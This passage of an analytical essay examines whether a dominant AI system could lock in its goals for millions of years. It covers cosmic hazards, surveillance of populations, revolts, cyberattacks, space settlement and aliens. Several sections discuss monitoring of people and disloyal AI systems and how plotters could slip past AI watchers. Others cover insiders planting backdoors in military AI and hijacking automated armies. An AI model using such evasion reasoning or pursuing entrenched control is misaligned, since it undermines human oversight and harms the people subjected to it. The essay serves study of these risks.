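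The lasting solution is to settle other solar systems. Finnveden and colleagues consider millions of years more than enough time to reach them, so the Sun threatens only an institution that never tries or has lost the ability. Settlements around other stars would also protect the AI system from an impact that melted the Earth's surface. They would protect it less well from a supernova if they were only a few light-years apart, because one explosion can affect planets within a few dozen light-years.

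### The end of usable energy

Other stars will burn out too, although the smallest ones use their fuel very slowly. Ord says that some stars in the galaxy will still be burning in about 10 trillion years, and that new ones will appear for millions of times as long. There would then be some starlight for roughly 10¹⁹ years.

The second law of thermodynamics sets a limit even after that. Energy spreads out until no temperature differences are left to drive an engine or a computer. A system could save fuel and run more slowly, but maintaining its records would still use energy. Error correction involves erasing mistakes, and by Landauer's principle erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A finite store of energy therefore allows only a finite number of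 corrections at any given temperature.

Waiting for the universe to cool would make the stored energy last longer. At a hundredth of the temperature, the same energy would correct a hundred times as many errors. But if the energy that drives the expansion of space stays constant, the temperature can't fall below about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, so the system would eventually run out of energy however long it waited.

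The protons in the system's hardware might also decay. *Two Cosmic Coincidences for Minimal Standard Model with General Relativity* (2017) estimates that protons would last at least 10¹⁰⁰ years under the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and all the forces except gravity. Some proposed extensions of the theory predict much earlier decay.

### Decay of the vacuum

Space itself may be unstable. The Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, exists everywhere, even in a vacuum. The field is like a ball resting in a hollow, because its present value has less energy than any value close to it. A much larger value might have even less energy, like a deeper valley beyond a hill. If so, quantum physics allows the field to tunnel through the hill to that value at some point in space.

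*Spontaneous symmetry breaking, gauge hierarchy and electroweak vacuum metastability* (2024) describes how vacuum decay would create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expands at essentially the speed of light. Atoms as they now exist could not survive inside it. No warning could arrive before the bubble, and no shelter would help. Distant copies of the AI system would escape only if the expansion of space had already carried them out of the bubble's reach.

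Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, estimated the lifetime of the vacuum at 10¹⁶¹ years and were 95 per cent confident that it exceeds 10⁶⁵ years. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) corrects one part of the calculation by 6 per cent, which shortens the lifetime slightly.

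The range is so wide because the decay rate per unit of volume is Ae^(−S), where S measures how hard the barrier is to tunnel through. Raising S from 400 to 440 would cut the rate by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. Small changes in the measured properties of particles can therefore change the estimated lifetime enormously.

The vacuum's stability depends most on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. A heavier top quark makes the vacuum less stable, and a heavier Higgs boson makes it more stable. *Two Cosmic Coincidences for Minimal Standard Model with General Relativity* treats the vacuum as able to decay when the top quark's mass is about 173.4 GeV and the Higgs boson's is about 125.7 GeV (GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). The vacuum would be completely stable if the top quark were 171 GeV instead, or if the Higgs boson were 130 GeV.

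*Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) puts the boundary for a completely stable vacuum at a top-quark mass of 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. Two leading values for the mass lie within about one standard deviation of that boundary, and another lies about 2.6 standard deviations above it, so physicists can't yet say whether the vacuum can decay. Andreassen and colleagues calculated that ruling out complete stability with high confidence would require measuring the top-quark mass with an uncertainty below 0.25 GeV, or measuring the strong nuclear force much more precisely.

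These results also assume that the Standard Model remains correct at energies far beyond any experiment. Undiscovered particles could make the vacuum more stable or less so. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a much weaker limit that doesn't depend on the details of particle physics, from a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, which estimates that the vacuum should decay less than once in a billion years on average. At a rate of once in a billion years, the chance of surviving a million years would be 99.9 per cent, but the chance of surviving a billion would be about 37 per cent. Confidence in an order that could last trillions of years therefore depends on the Standard Model calculation being at least roughly right.

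### Dark energy and the Big Rip

Dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of space, could end everything sooner. Physicists describe it with a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If w is constant, the density is multiplied by a^(−3(1+w)) when distances in the universe grow by a factor a. The standard assumption is that w = −1, which keeps the density constant. If w is below −1, which physicists call phantom dark energy, the density rises as space expands.

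If w stayed below −1 forever, the density would become infinite in a finite time. In this Big Rip, the expansion would tear apart galaxies, then stars and planets, and finally atoms. If w is constant, the time remaining is roughly 11 billion years divided by the gap between w and −1. At w = −1.1 the universe would have about 110 billion years left, and at −1.01 about 1.1 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues include a Big Rip among the possible limits on a stable institution, but note that standard cosmology doesn't predict one.

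The best recent evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope survey whose second data release covers more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, according to *Gravitational-Susceptibility Dip Behind DESI's results* (2026). Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern of known size in the distribution of matter. Astronomers can work out how fast space expanded at different times by measuring how large that pattern appears at different distances.

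The results favour dark energy that changes over time. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) describes a best-fitting history in which w was below −1 in the distant past but is above −1 today. In this history, dark energy's density peaked nearly 5 billion years ago and has been falling since. A Big Rip would require phantom behaviour (w below −1) in the future, so this history makes one look less likely than the past phantom phase alone might suggest.

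The evidence isn't conclusive. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports a 3.1-standard-deviation preference for changing dark energy when astronomers combine the survey with the afterglow of the Big Bang. Adding supernova observations gives 2.8 to 4.2, depending on the catalogue, but physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. The crossing of −1 is also hard to explain. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) says it poses severe difficulties for theories in which a single field produces dark energy, and some physicists are exploring changes to the theory of gravity instead.

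If dark energy is thinning out, the future depends on whether it keeps doing so. The expansion might stop accelerating, and space could then keep getting colder. A system that waited could get more use out of its remaining energy, and distant galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach might remain accessible. Dark energy could also become negative, which could eventually make the universe collapse. We can't tell from the survey which outcome to expect, because the formula that astronomers fit to the data describes the past, and no theory justifies extending it for trillions of years.

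## Could people, rival AI systems or new technology overturn it?

Unlike volcanoes, people and rival AI systems can study a defence and plan around it. Finnveden and colleagues still argue that nobody inside a dominant AI system's territory could overthrow it. Their argument is convincing for ordinary people, because the system could eventually have the resources to watch them. It is less convincing for attackers who take over the system's own software, or who invent something that multiplies their strength before anyone notices.

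### Why a revolt would probably fail

The argument assumes a dominant institution that can produce as many loyal AI systems as it wants and tries to stay in power for as long as possible. These systems do every essential job, from commanding the army to running power stations, so a general strike would do the institution no serious harm. Opponents would have to take active steps, such as building a weapon or breaking into a data centre, and the institution can watch for those.

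In principle, the AI system could replace the whole population with loyal AI systems, or assign one loyal AI to watch each person constantly. Finnveden and colleagues think either measure would go far beyond what stability requires.

The watchers would make mistakes, but a serious plot takes many steps, and each step gives them another chance to notice. Suppose a plot takes 30 steps and the watchers have a 20 per cent chance of noticing each one. About 1 plot in 800 would reach the end unnoticed. If people started 1,000 plots a year, roughly one a year would go unnoticed, though it might still fail. If the watchers had a 57 per cent chance of noticing each step, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that even one plot would reach the end unnoticed in a million years.

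This calculation assumes that the watchers' mistakes are independent. A watcher that doesn't understand what it is seeing might miss all 30 steps for the same reason. If every watcher had the same design, plotters who found one blind spot could use it anywhere.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that a regime might not need to watch its citizens. Most new beings will probably be AI systems, and a regime that could choose their preferences, and perhaps those of human children, could create a population that supported it. The regime would then depend even more on alignment, because a flaw in its alignment methods could affect its citizens and its soldiers at the same time.

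Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system able to prevent revolutions could still let its people change things by voting.

### What it would need to control

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could probably manage with much less surveillance. They are less sure how much less, but suggest that it would need to control three things:

- Weapons: opponents might build up enough strength to defend themselves, which would be hard to hide. They might instead try to destroy the system, but with copies of everything important in many places, this would take worldwide destruction.
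- Escape: people who left the system's reach could build their own civilisation and eventually threaten it. This would matter less if the system already controlled all accessible resources in space.
- Perhaps some ideas: human dictators censor ideas partly because their supporters might change sides. An AI regime would have less reason to do so, unless certain arguments could unsettle its AI systems or some technology, such as better AI than its own, could threaten it.

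Some dangerous weapons might be easy to hide. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that 10 billion lethal drones, each the size of a large beetle, would take up about 160,000 cubic metres, less than the volume of one large aircraft hangar. They think someone could build such a force quickly and secretly, and note that drone swarms currently cost much less to build than to stop.

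These drones would kill people, so a system that didn't depend on people could survive the attack. They would be a more effective threat against a system whose goal was to protect people, because their owners could hold the population hostage. A regime with humane goals might therefore be easier to coerce than one whose only goal was its own survival.

Preventing such attacks could require extensive surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues argue that any civilisation that wanted to avoid imminent destruction would have the same need, so the surveillance isn't a drawback specific to stability.

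### The cost of watching everyone

A report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy concluded that, given suitable software, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's performance. Finnveden and colleagues use a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. At those rates, one human-level watcher for each of 8 billion people would need 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second.

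In early 2026, the world had AI computing power equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The H100 is a widely used chip that can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second at its peak, so 15 million of them could do about 3 × 10²² operations a second.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. The table shows how long the world would take to reach the required amount if growth continued at that rate, or if it slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year.

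| | 10¹⁵ operations a second per watcher | 10¹⁶ operations a second per watcher |
|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents needed | 4 billion | 40 billion |
| Multiple of the early 2026 stock | 270 | 2,700 |
| People per watcher with the early 2026 stock | 270 | 2,700 |
| Years needed at 2.6 times a year | 6 | 8 |
| Years needed at 1.5 times a year | 14 | 19 |

At the lower requirement, the chips that existed in early 2026 could run one watcher for every 270 people if they did nothing else. East Germany's secret police had about one full-time employee for every 180 people.

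Growth may slow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. The estimates of the stock are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that span a factor of about two for most of its figures, counts some chips that aren't yet running, and uses peak speeds that chips may not reach. But if the true stock were ten times smaller, growth of 2.6 times a year would make up the difference in about two and a half years.

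Money and electricity look like larger obstacles for now. Finnveden and colleagues give a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for the computing power to run one watcher. That comes to about $88,000 per person per year, or $700 trillion for everyone, around six times annual world output. They note that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A sixfold fall would reduce the total to about the size of annual world output, and a 300-fold fall would reduce it to about 2 per cent of world output.

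Four billion H100s and the rest of their data centres would also use about 6 terawatts, while the world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. Newer chips use less energy per operation, and efficiency can probably improve a lot more, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

The regime could save most of this by having simple software screen everyone and pass only suspicious activity to a human-level watcher. If the software passed on 1 per cent of what it screened, the human-level watchers would need only about 3 to 27 times the early 2026 stock. But plotters could then escape attention by fooling only the simple software.

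Besides computing power for the AI's thinking, the regime would need cameras or other sensors wherever people might build something dangerous, and robots close enough to stop them. A system that controlled most of the world's industry could probably provide both, so a lack of resources is unlikely to prevent it from watching a population for long.

### Watching other AI systems

More computing power makes it easier to watch people, because the population grows slowly. It doesn't solve the problem of watching disloyal AI systems, because extra chips can run more of those too. If watching each one took as much computing power as running it, the regime would have to control at least half of the world's computing power to watch them all.

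A watcher might also fail to understand a system much more capable than itself. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a dominant institution might have to keep its own AI as capable as any other, possibly by banning anything better. A ban would be easier to enforce if a few owners held most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Enforcement would be harder if better software later allowed a small hidden cluster of old chips to run a dangerous system.

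### Shared software as a single point of failure

Finnveden and colleagues identify cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about threats to a dominant institution. They suggest that some hacks might cause worldwide problems if power were centralised, but not if it were spread out. Shared software can be dangerous even without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, many of which people had to repair by hand.

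MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a cyberattack on an automated army can give the attacker control of it. A weak group would then not need to match the regime's strength, because it could use the regime's own drones and surveillance. This would be a disruption even if the system's subjects noticed no change, because the system would pursue different goals. Once the attackers had fixed the flaw that let them in, they might be as hard to remove as the regime they replaced.

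The system could have a flaw from the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how insiders could hide instructions in military AI systems, or leave a backdoor that lets them take control later. If someone planted a backdoor before the regime made its master copies, every backup would contain it. Restoring the system from its original files is a good defence against drift, but it would also restore the backdoor. A regime that had seized power in this way would have good reason to suspect that others had left backdoors too.

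Using several different AI designs would make a complete takeover less likely but a partial one more likely. Suppose a regime runs on five separately written designs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance per century of letting attackers in. If attackers need at least three designs to control the regime, the risk of a complete takeover is about 0.9 per cent per century, compared with 10 per cent for a single design. But the chance that they capture at least one design rises to 41 per cent. If each design runs a fifth of the army, attackers who capture one could start a war even if they could not take over the regime.

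Engineers could also disconnect the most important weapons from any network, or prove mathematically that critical programs do what their specifications require. Such proofs work well for fairly small programs with precise requirements. Good judgement in a large AI system is much harder to specify, and an attacker might mislead the system with a carefully designed message without changing any of its code.

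It isn't clear whether software security will eventually favour defenders. Until someone can show that it will, a cyberattack seems the most plausible way for a small group to overturn a dominant AI system.

### Could an invention let a weak group win?

An invention could help a weak group only if it made up for the whole difference in resources before the regime copied it or destroyed the group. Inventions can have very large effects. Nuclear weapons increased the destructive power of the world's explosives ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. But the first atomic bombs required an enormous state programme, and a dominant system would be much better placed than its opponents to run one.

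Machines that copy themselves would be a more serious problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss *atomically precise manufacturing*, a mostly hypothetical technology that would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. They think it could eventually produce machines, including non-biological viruses, that replicate quickly and have no natural predators.

Suppose a group with a millionth of the regime's industrial capacity secretly built machines that doubled in number every week. With enough energy and materials, the group would catch up in about 20 weeks. If the regime had a thousand times more capacity, catching up would take only ten weeks longer. The regime's safety would therefore depend mostly on how quickly it noticed the machines, and very little on the size of its lead.

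### Would technological maturity end such surprises?

Finnveden and colleagues, like MacAskill, expect the danger from new technology to disappear at technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill adds that progress should slow even before then, as society explores more of the possible inventions. This is plausible as a long-run tendency, because the laws of physics don't change and the easiest discoveries tend to come first.

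A regime would find it hard to know that it had reached technological maturity. After 10,000 years without a major invention, it could be 95 per cent confident only that such inventions arrive less than about three times every 10,000 years on average, which would still allow about 300 in the next million years. A complete theory of physics would give it more confidence, but might not reveal everything that could be built, just as people have known the rules of chess for centuries and still find new ways to play.

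A regime that stopped research early to protect its goals would leave many inventions for someone else to find, so it would have to prevent everyone from doing dangerous research for as long as it lasted. It also wouldn't know exactly what that research might produce, which would make it harder to decide what to ban.

Technological maturity could make a regime less secure. If the final set of technologies included a cheap weapon that nobody could stop, no later invention would provide a defence. Maturity therefore supports stability only if mature technology gives an advantage to whoever is already in power, and nobody knows yet whether it would.

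### How secure would a new regime be?

A regime would have to survive its early years before it could benefit from these long-run protections. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could make growth accelerate so quickly that a small lead becomes a very large one. In a simple model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an economy's size at time t is e^(tⁿ), with n greater than 1. If n = 2 and one economy is one unit of time ahead of another on the same path, the leading economy is about 20 times larger when the trailing one reaches t = 1 and about 150 times larger when the trailing one reaches t = 2.

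The same formula implies that the lead would disappear if growth slowed enough. With n = 0.5, the leading economy would be only 1.5 times larger at t = 1, and the ratio would keep falling toward 1. A country that became dominant because it was slightly ahead during a burst of growth would therefore have to use its lead while it lasted, for example by disarming its rivals or controlling their access to chips.

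MacAskill thinks short periods of security could build on one another. In his Forethought essay, he imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Seventeen such periods would cover more than a million years. But if each period carried a 5 per cent risk of losing power, the regime would have only about a 42 per cent chance of surviving all 17. The risk in each period would have to fall as the periods got longer.

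### Several powers instead of one

No single group is close to dominance today. OpenAI probably used the most AI computing power of the leading developers at the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was roughly a tenth of the world's total. Countries are less evenly matched. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

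MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest after AGI. If he is wrong, several powers might each use AI to preserve their own goals. Whether this arrangement could last would depend on the *offence-defence balance*, the resources needed to take or destroy a territory compared with those needed to hold it. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that if defence took far fewer resources than attack, even weak powers could keep their territory indefinitely. He acknowledges that earlier advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary, so defence would have to stay ahead until technological maturity and beyond.

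Defence seems unlikely to have the advantage on Earth, where cheap drones and nuclear weapons already make attack easier than protection, although distance might help defenders in space. Better defences can also be dangerous while countries are developing them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an effective missile shield. Its owner could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so a rival might strike before the shield was ready.

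Treaties could make a balance of power more secure. Two powers could design all their military and police AI systems to obey a shared agreement, and let each other inspect those systems. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that third-party "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement, perhaps even after both sides regretted it. A power could also commit its AI systems to retaliate against any attack. This would discourage invasion, but a false alarm might start a war.

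Inspection works only on systems that the inspectors know about. One side could obey the treaty with its official army and hide a hangar full of drones somewhere else. To rule that out, the enforcer would need to be able to search both countries and defeat either of them. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which groups with different values design an AI system around a compromise and give it military power to enforce it. Such an enforcer would itself be a dominant AI system, with the compromise as its goal.

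Without such an enforcer, several powers using different software would be less vulnerable than a single regime to an attack that disabled everything at once. But the balance of power between them would have to survive every crisis, and if one ever conquered the others, that balance would be unlikely to return.

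## What would space settlement and alien civilisations do to its stability?

Settling other stars would make a dominant AI system much harder to destroy, because a disaster such as an asteroid strike in one solar system would not affect its copies in others. The same distances would make the system much harder to keep unified, since no signal can travel faster than light and messages between copies would take years. Expansion would also bring the system closer to any alien civilisations, which might be as powerful as it was.

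### How distance would divide the system

Sending a message to the nearest star and receiving a reply would take more than eight years. An exchange across the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, would take 200,000 years, so branches on opposite edges could complete only five in a million years. An exchange with the Andromeda galaxy would take 5 million years.

On Earth, most safeguards that could keep a system's goals fixed depend on quick communication. Repair crews replace a lost copy within days, judges compare their verdicts, and a central group rules on hard cases. A branch 50,000 light-years from the centre would wait at least 100,000 years for a ruling, so in practice it would have to decide for itself.

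A system whose only goal was to outlive the Earth could avoid most of this problem by staying in a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages take a few years. But Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in would be possible even if the system settled many galaxies. Every expedition could carry the same goals, protected by error correction. The expeditions might develop different procedures and rules of thumb, but they could carry a preset method for resolving disagreements if they ever met.

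For example, two branches of a system that exists to preserve democracy might meet after a million years apart. One gives every copy of a mind its own vote, while the other gives all the copies a single shared vote. Under the preset method, they might restart a judge from the original file, brief it on both histories and accept its verdict. This should work well for honest differences, but less well if one branch had drifted, because that branch might no longer want to follow the method. The branches could check that their original files matched, but this wouldn't prove that both still acted on them.

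The centre could also send new orders to settlers after they had left. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes small spacecraft carrying an AI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base at the destination, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. The centre could then correct a branch's mistakes, but a centre that had drifted, or anyone who could forge its signals, could also change the goals of every branch.

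Distance therefore makes a goal more likely to survive somewhere but less likely to control all settled space. Suppose a system has 1,000 branches, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of losing the original goals over a million years. About 900 would probably keep them, and the chance that all the branches would keep them, or that all would lose them, is practically zero. Whether the order had survived would then depend on what the hundred or so branches that lost the goals could do to the rest.

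### Would the fastest settlers win?

Distance also makes it hard to stop anyone from racing ahead. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who travel from star to star, with each star going to whoever lands first. A colony builds up resources for a while and then launches N ships. If one in A ships survives the journey, each colony founds G = N/A new colonies on average.

When G is greater than 1 at the frontier, some settlers can gain by trading part of that growth for speed. A colony that launches 1,000 ships and loses 990 founds ten new colonies. It could launch earlier, when it has fewer ships, or send them farther and lose more, and still found at least one colony ahead of everyone else's. Its descendants would then form the new frontier and could make the same trade again. This stops only when G falls to 1, meaning that on average one ship from each colony survives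 to found another.

Settlers at this frontier would value tough ships very highly. If only one ordinary ship in a trillion survived a journey, ships that faced half the danger per light-year would survive one time in a million, and halving the danger again would raise this to one in a thousand. A colony that used its resources for anything else, such as enforcing a constitution, would fall behind. Over time, through selection, the only settlers left at the frontier would be those whose behaviour served expansion alone.

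This result depends on assumptions that Hanson states. The settlers' values must differ or be able to mutate, and colonies must be free to act on those values. It must also be true that nobody can enforce ownership of empty stars, and that the expansion lasts long enough for selection to take effect.

Carl Shulman replies on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), that a civilisation could have goals besides expansion and still spread almost as fast. He imagines one civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and a neighbour that only wants to expand. Both send out self-replicating probes as fast as they can. The first civilisation's probes also carry an instruction to start creating happy lives once they have claimed the most distant stars they can reach.

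A probe would already need to carry an AI, star charts and enormous technical records. Shulman suggests that the extra instruction might add a billionth to this data and slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind its rival, a delay of less than four days. The gap would eventually matter if probes could travel without limit, but the expansion of space keeps them from reaching galaxies more than a few billion light-years away, and the gap would grow to ten light-years only after 10 trillion light-years of travel.

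Hanson agreed in the comments that patient settlers could do this if they controlled a large share of the early frontier and competed as hard as everyone else until the race was over. He thought it would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

Shulman is convincing about how much carrying a goal would handicap a system, but a rival might have faster ships. Suppose a system's probes have a million-year head start and travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Rival probes travelling at almost exactly the speed of light would catch them after about 100 million years. If the system's probes travelled at 99.99 per cent, catching up would take about 10 billion years, and there would be little left to claim by then. A head start is therefore close to permanent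 only for a system whose ships are nearly as fast as physics allows. A system that stopped its research early to protect its goals might never build such ships.

Hanson (2008) argues that the settlers' behaviour will depend on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A dominant AI system in place before the first launches could provide this coordination by sending every probe with the same goals. Selection could then act on little except errors and drift. If several powers left Earth separately, with different goals and no agreement between them, Hanson's model would describe the settlers' behaviour better.

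### When can a civilisation choose its future?

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming, which nobody chose for humanity as a whole. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land.

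Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could in principle let people choose their future:

- A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that people don't want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers agree on such bans and keep to them.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders could remain hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

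If avoiding an evolutionary future requires at least one of these three conditions, the probability of such a future is at least the probability that all three fail. Assadi estimates this by multiplying the chance of no world government, the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage given neither of the others. If these were 60, 70 and 50 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 21 per cent, assuming that humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AI first.

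A dominant AI system would act as a world government as long as it controlled everyone who could compete with it. Assadi points out that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. In space, the AI system's own branches could become its competitors. They would then need either treaties or defences that no rival could overcome.

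Treaties are hard to verify even between neighbours. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear disarmament inspection software that had to look legitimate to expert judges while secretly approving fake warheads. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. An inspector from another star would have the same problem, and their information would also be years or millennia old. A defensive advantage therefore looks like the most important of Assadi's conditions between distant branches.

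### Attack and defence between the stars

Phil Torres has argued that space colonies would be in constant conflict because no authority could police them all. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* rejects this Hobbesian view as "largely flawed and unpersuasive". The risk of conflict depends largely on whether an attack could succeed. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that defenders would usually win, though he warns that he isn't a physicist.

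Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains the argument using two civilisations in neighbouring galaxies. Each uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. He considers attacks with lasers, high-speed projectiles and invasion fleets.

Wiblin says that a civilisation able to coordinate collectors around stars across its whole galaxy could aim about 10³⁵ watts at a planet in the next galaxy. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about a thousandth of a second. The target would get no warning, because nothing could arrive before the light. But the attacker would see the target where it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, a habitat that had changed its speed by 10 kilometres a second could be up to about 170 light-years from where the attacker expected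 it to be. A careful defender would therefore take fuel out of its stars and spread it among billions of habitats on unpredictable paths.

Projectiles could steer toward a moving target, but they travel more slowly than light. If a projectile travels d light-years at a fraction β of light speed, a defender who sees the launch has d(1/β − 1) years to prepare. The table compares this warning time with the delay that makes lasers inaccurate.

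| Distance to the target | Age of a laser's aim when it hits | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light-years (neighbouring stars) | 8 years | 5 months | 15 days |
| 50,000 light-years (half the Milky Way's width) | 100,000 years | 5,600 years | 500 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Even a defender who noticed a projectile late could use a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, without having to destroy it. The projectile would then probably miss everything. Wiblin points out that deflecting a projectile this way takes far less energy than launching it.

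An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. A passage from Millidge's essay in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains why this takes so much fuel. Equipment at home can accelerate the ships, but they have to carry their own fuel for braking. A rocket that brakes from a fraction β of light speed with exhaust at speed u must start with ((1 + β)/(1 − β))^(c/2u) times its final mass, where c is the speed of light. With exhaust at a tenth of light speed, braking from half of light speed requires a starting mass of 243 tonnes for each tonne that arrives, and braking from 90 per cent requires about 2.5 million tonnes. The exhaust would also reveal the fleet's position for thousands of years.

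Settlers and invaders both have to brake when they reach a galaxy, but settlers reaching an empty one face no defenders. This difference is the main reason to expect that whoever arrives first could stay. Wiblin adds that even a system that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading the next.

The argument is weaker between star systems than between galaxies, as the table shows. A power at the next star would have information only four years old, and its fastest projectiles would give very little warning. Moving habitats would still be hard to hit with lasers, since changing speed by 10 kilometres a second would put a habitat 2.5 billion kilometres from its expected position after eight years. But planets, and collectors fixed around a star, would be easy targets.

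Several things could reverse the defender's advantage:

- The most productive structures might have to stay in fixed places, so a civilisation that kept moving would become poorer than its rivals.
- A few self-replicating machines might get past the sensors and build an army inside the defender's territory.
- Attackers might be able to set off a chain reaction that destroyed whole regions of space.
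- A message might be able to take over the software of the AI that received it. Distance offers no protection against this, because the message would travel at the speed of light and could wait for its target to read it.

Wiblin also allows for an attacker that values destruction for its own sake and doesn't care what it loses by fighting. Such an attacker might still prefer to negotiate, and a very visible war might lead other civilisations to intervene.

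MacAskill argues that if defence has a lasting advantage, the original distribution of star systems could last indefinitely. That distribution might depend on who arrived first, who bid most at an auction, or some agreed principle. Owners could later trade or give stars away, but the first allocation would still strongly influence the final one. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges that advanced AI could bring.

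A dominant AI system that controlled these first launches could therefore claim nearly everything. If several powers shared the launches, they might divide space into stable territories and pursue different goals in each. Early events would still have decided much of that future, even though no single system ruled it.

### Could one settler destroy the galaxy?

Settling many stars protects a civilisation from disasters that stay local. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that settling them also creates many more independent groups that could cause a galaxy-wide disaster. His examples include self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself) and vacuum decay triggered deliberately or by accident.

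If a billion solar systems each had a one in a trillion chance per year of starting such a disaster, the risk to the galaxy would be about 1 in 1,000 per year. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over a million years, each system's annual chance would have to be below 1 in 10¹⁷. Extra settlements would reduce the risk of losing everything to local accidents, but each would also be another place where a galaxy-wide accident could start.

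Stone concludes that a galaxy-ending disaster is almost inevitable without extremely widespread and effective governance. A dominant AI system could provide this by putting a loyal AI on every ship to prevent dangerous experiments. But if one of these AIs drifted from its goals, the nearest help might be years away. If Stone is right, people have a reason to want a dominant system in space, but its reliability also matters more, because one faulty branch of the system could destroy all the others.

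One commenter on Stone's post replies that most of these disasters either can be defended against, as with self-replicating machines, or depend on doubtful physics. This seems right about the machines, since a prepared civilisation could watch for them and destroy them early. The reply is less reassuring about vacuum decay, which nobody could stop. Cosmic rays already collide with far more energy than any particle accelerator has produced, and space hasn't decayed. That is good evidence that accelerators like today's are safe, but we can infer little from it about what a civilisation could do on purpose with the output of a whole star.

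Another commenter expects probes to be flying apart at close to the speed of light before these risks add up, so a disaster could destroy most of what people value but not all of it. This would work against anything that spreads more slowly than the probes, but speed alone wouldn't save them from vacuum decay. If a probe left a million years before the decay began and travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, a bubble of decay expanding at light speed would catch it 100 million years after its launch. Settling galaxies so distant that the expansion of space puts them beyond the bubble's reach could make total destruction much less likely, although every nearer settlement would still be lost.

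### When would it meet aliens?

The dominant AI system could do little about rivals that had developed on other planets. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects to talk of values lasting forever because even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. This estimate comes from the *grabby aliens* model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which he wrote with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson.

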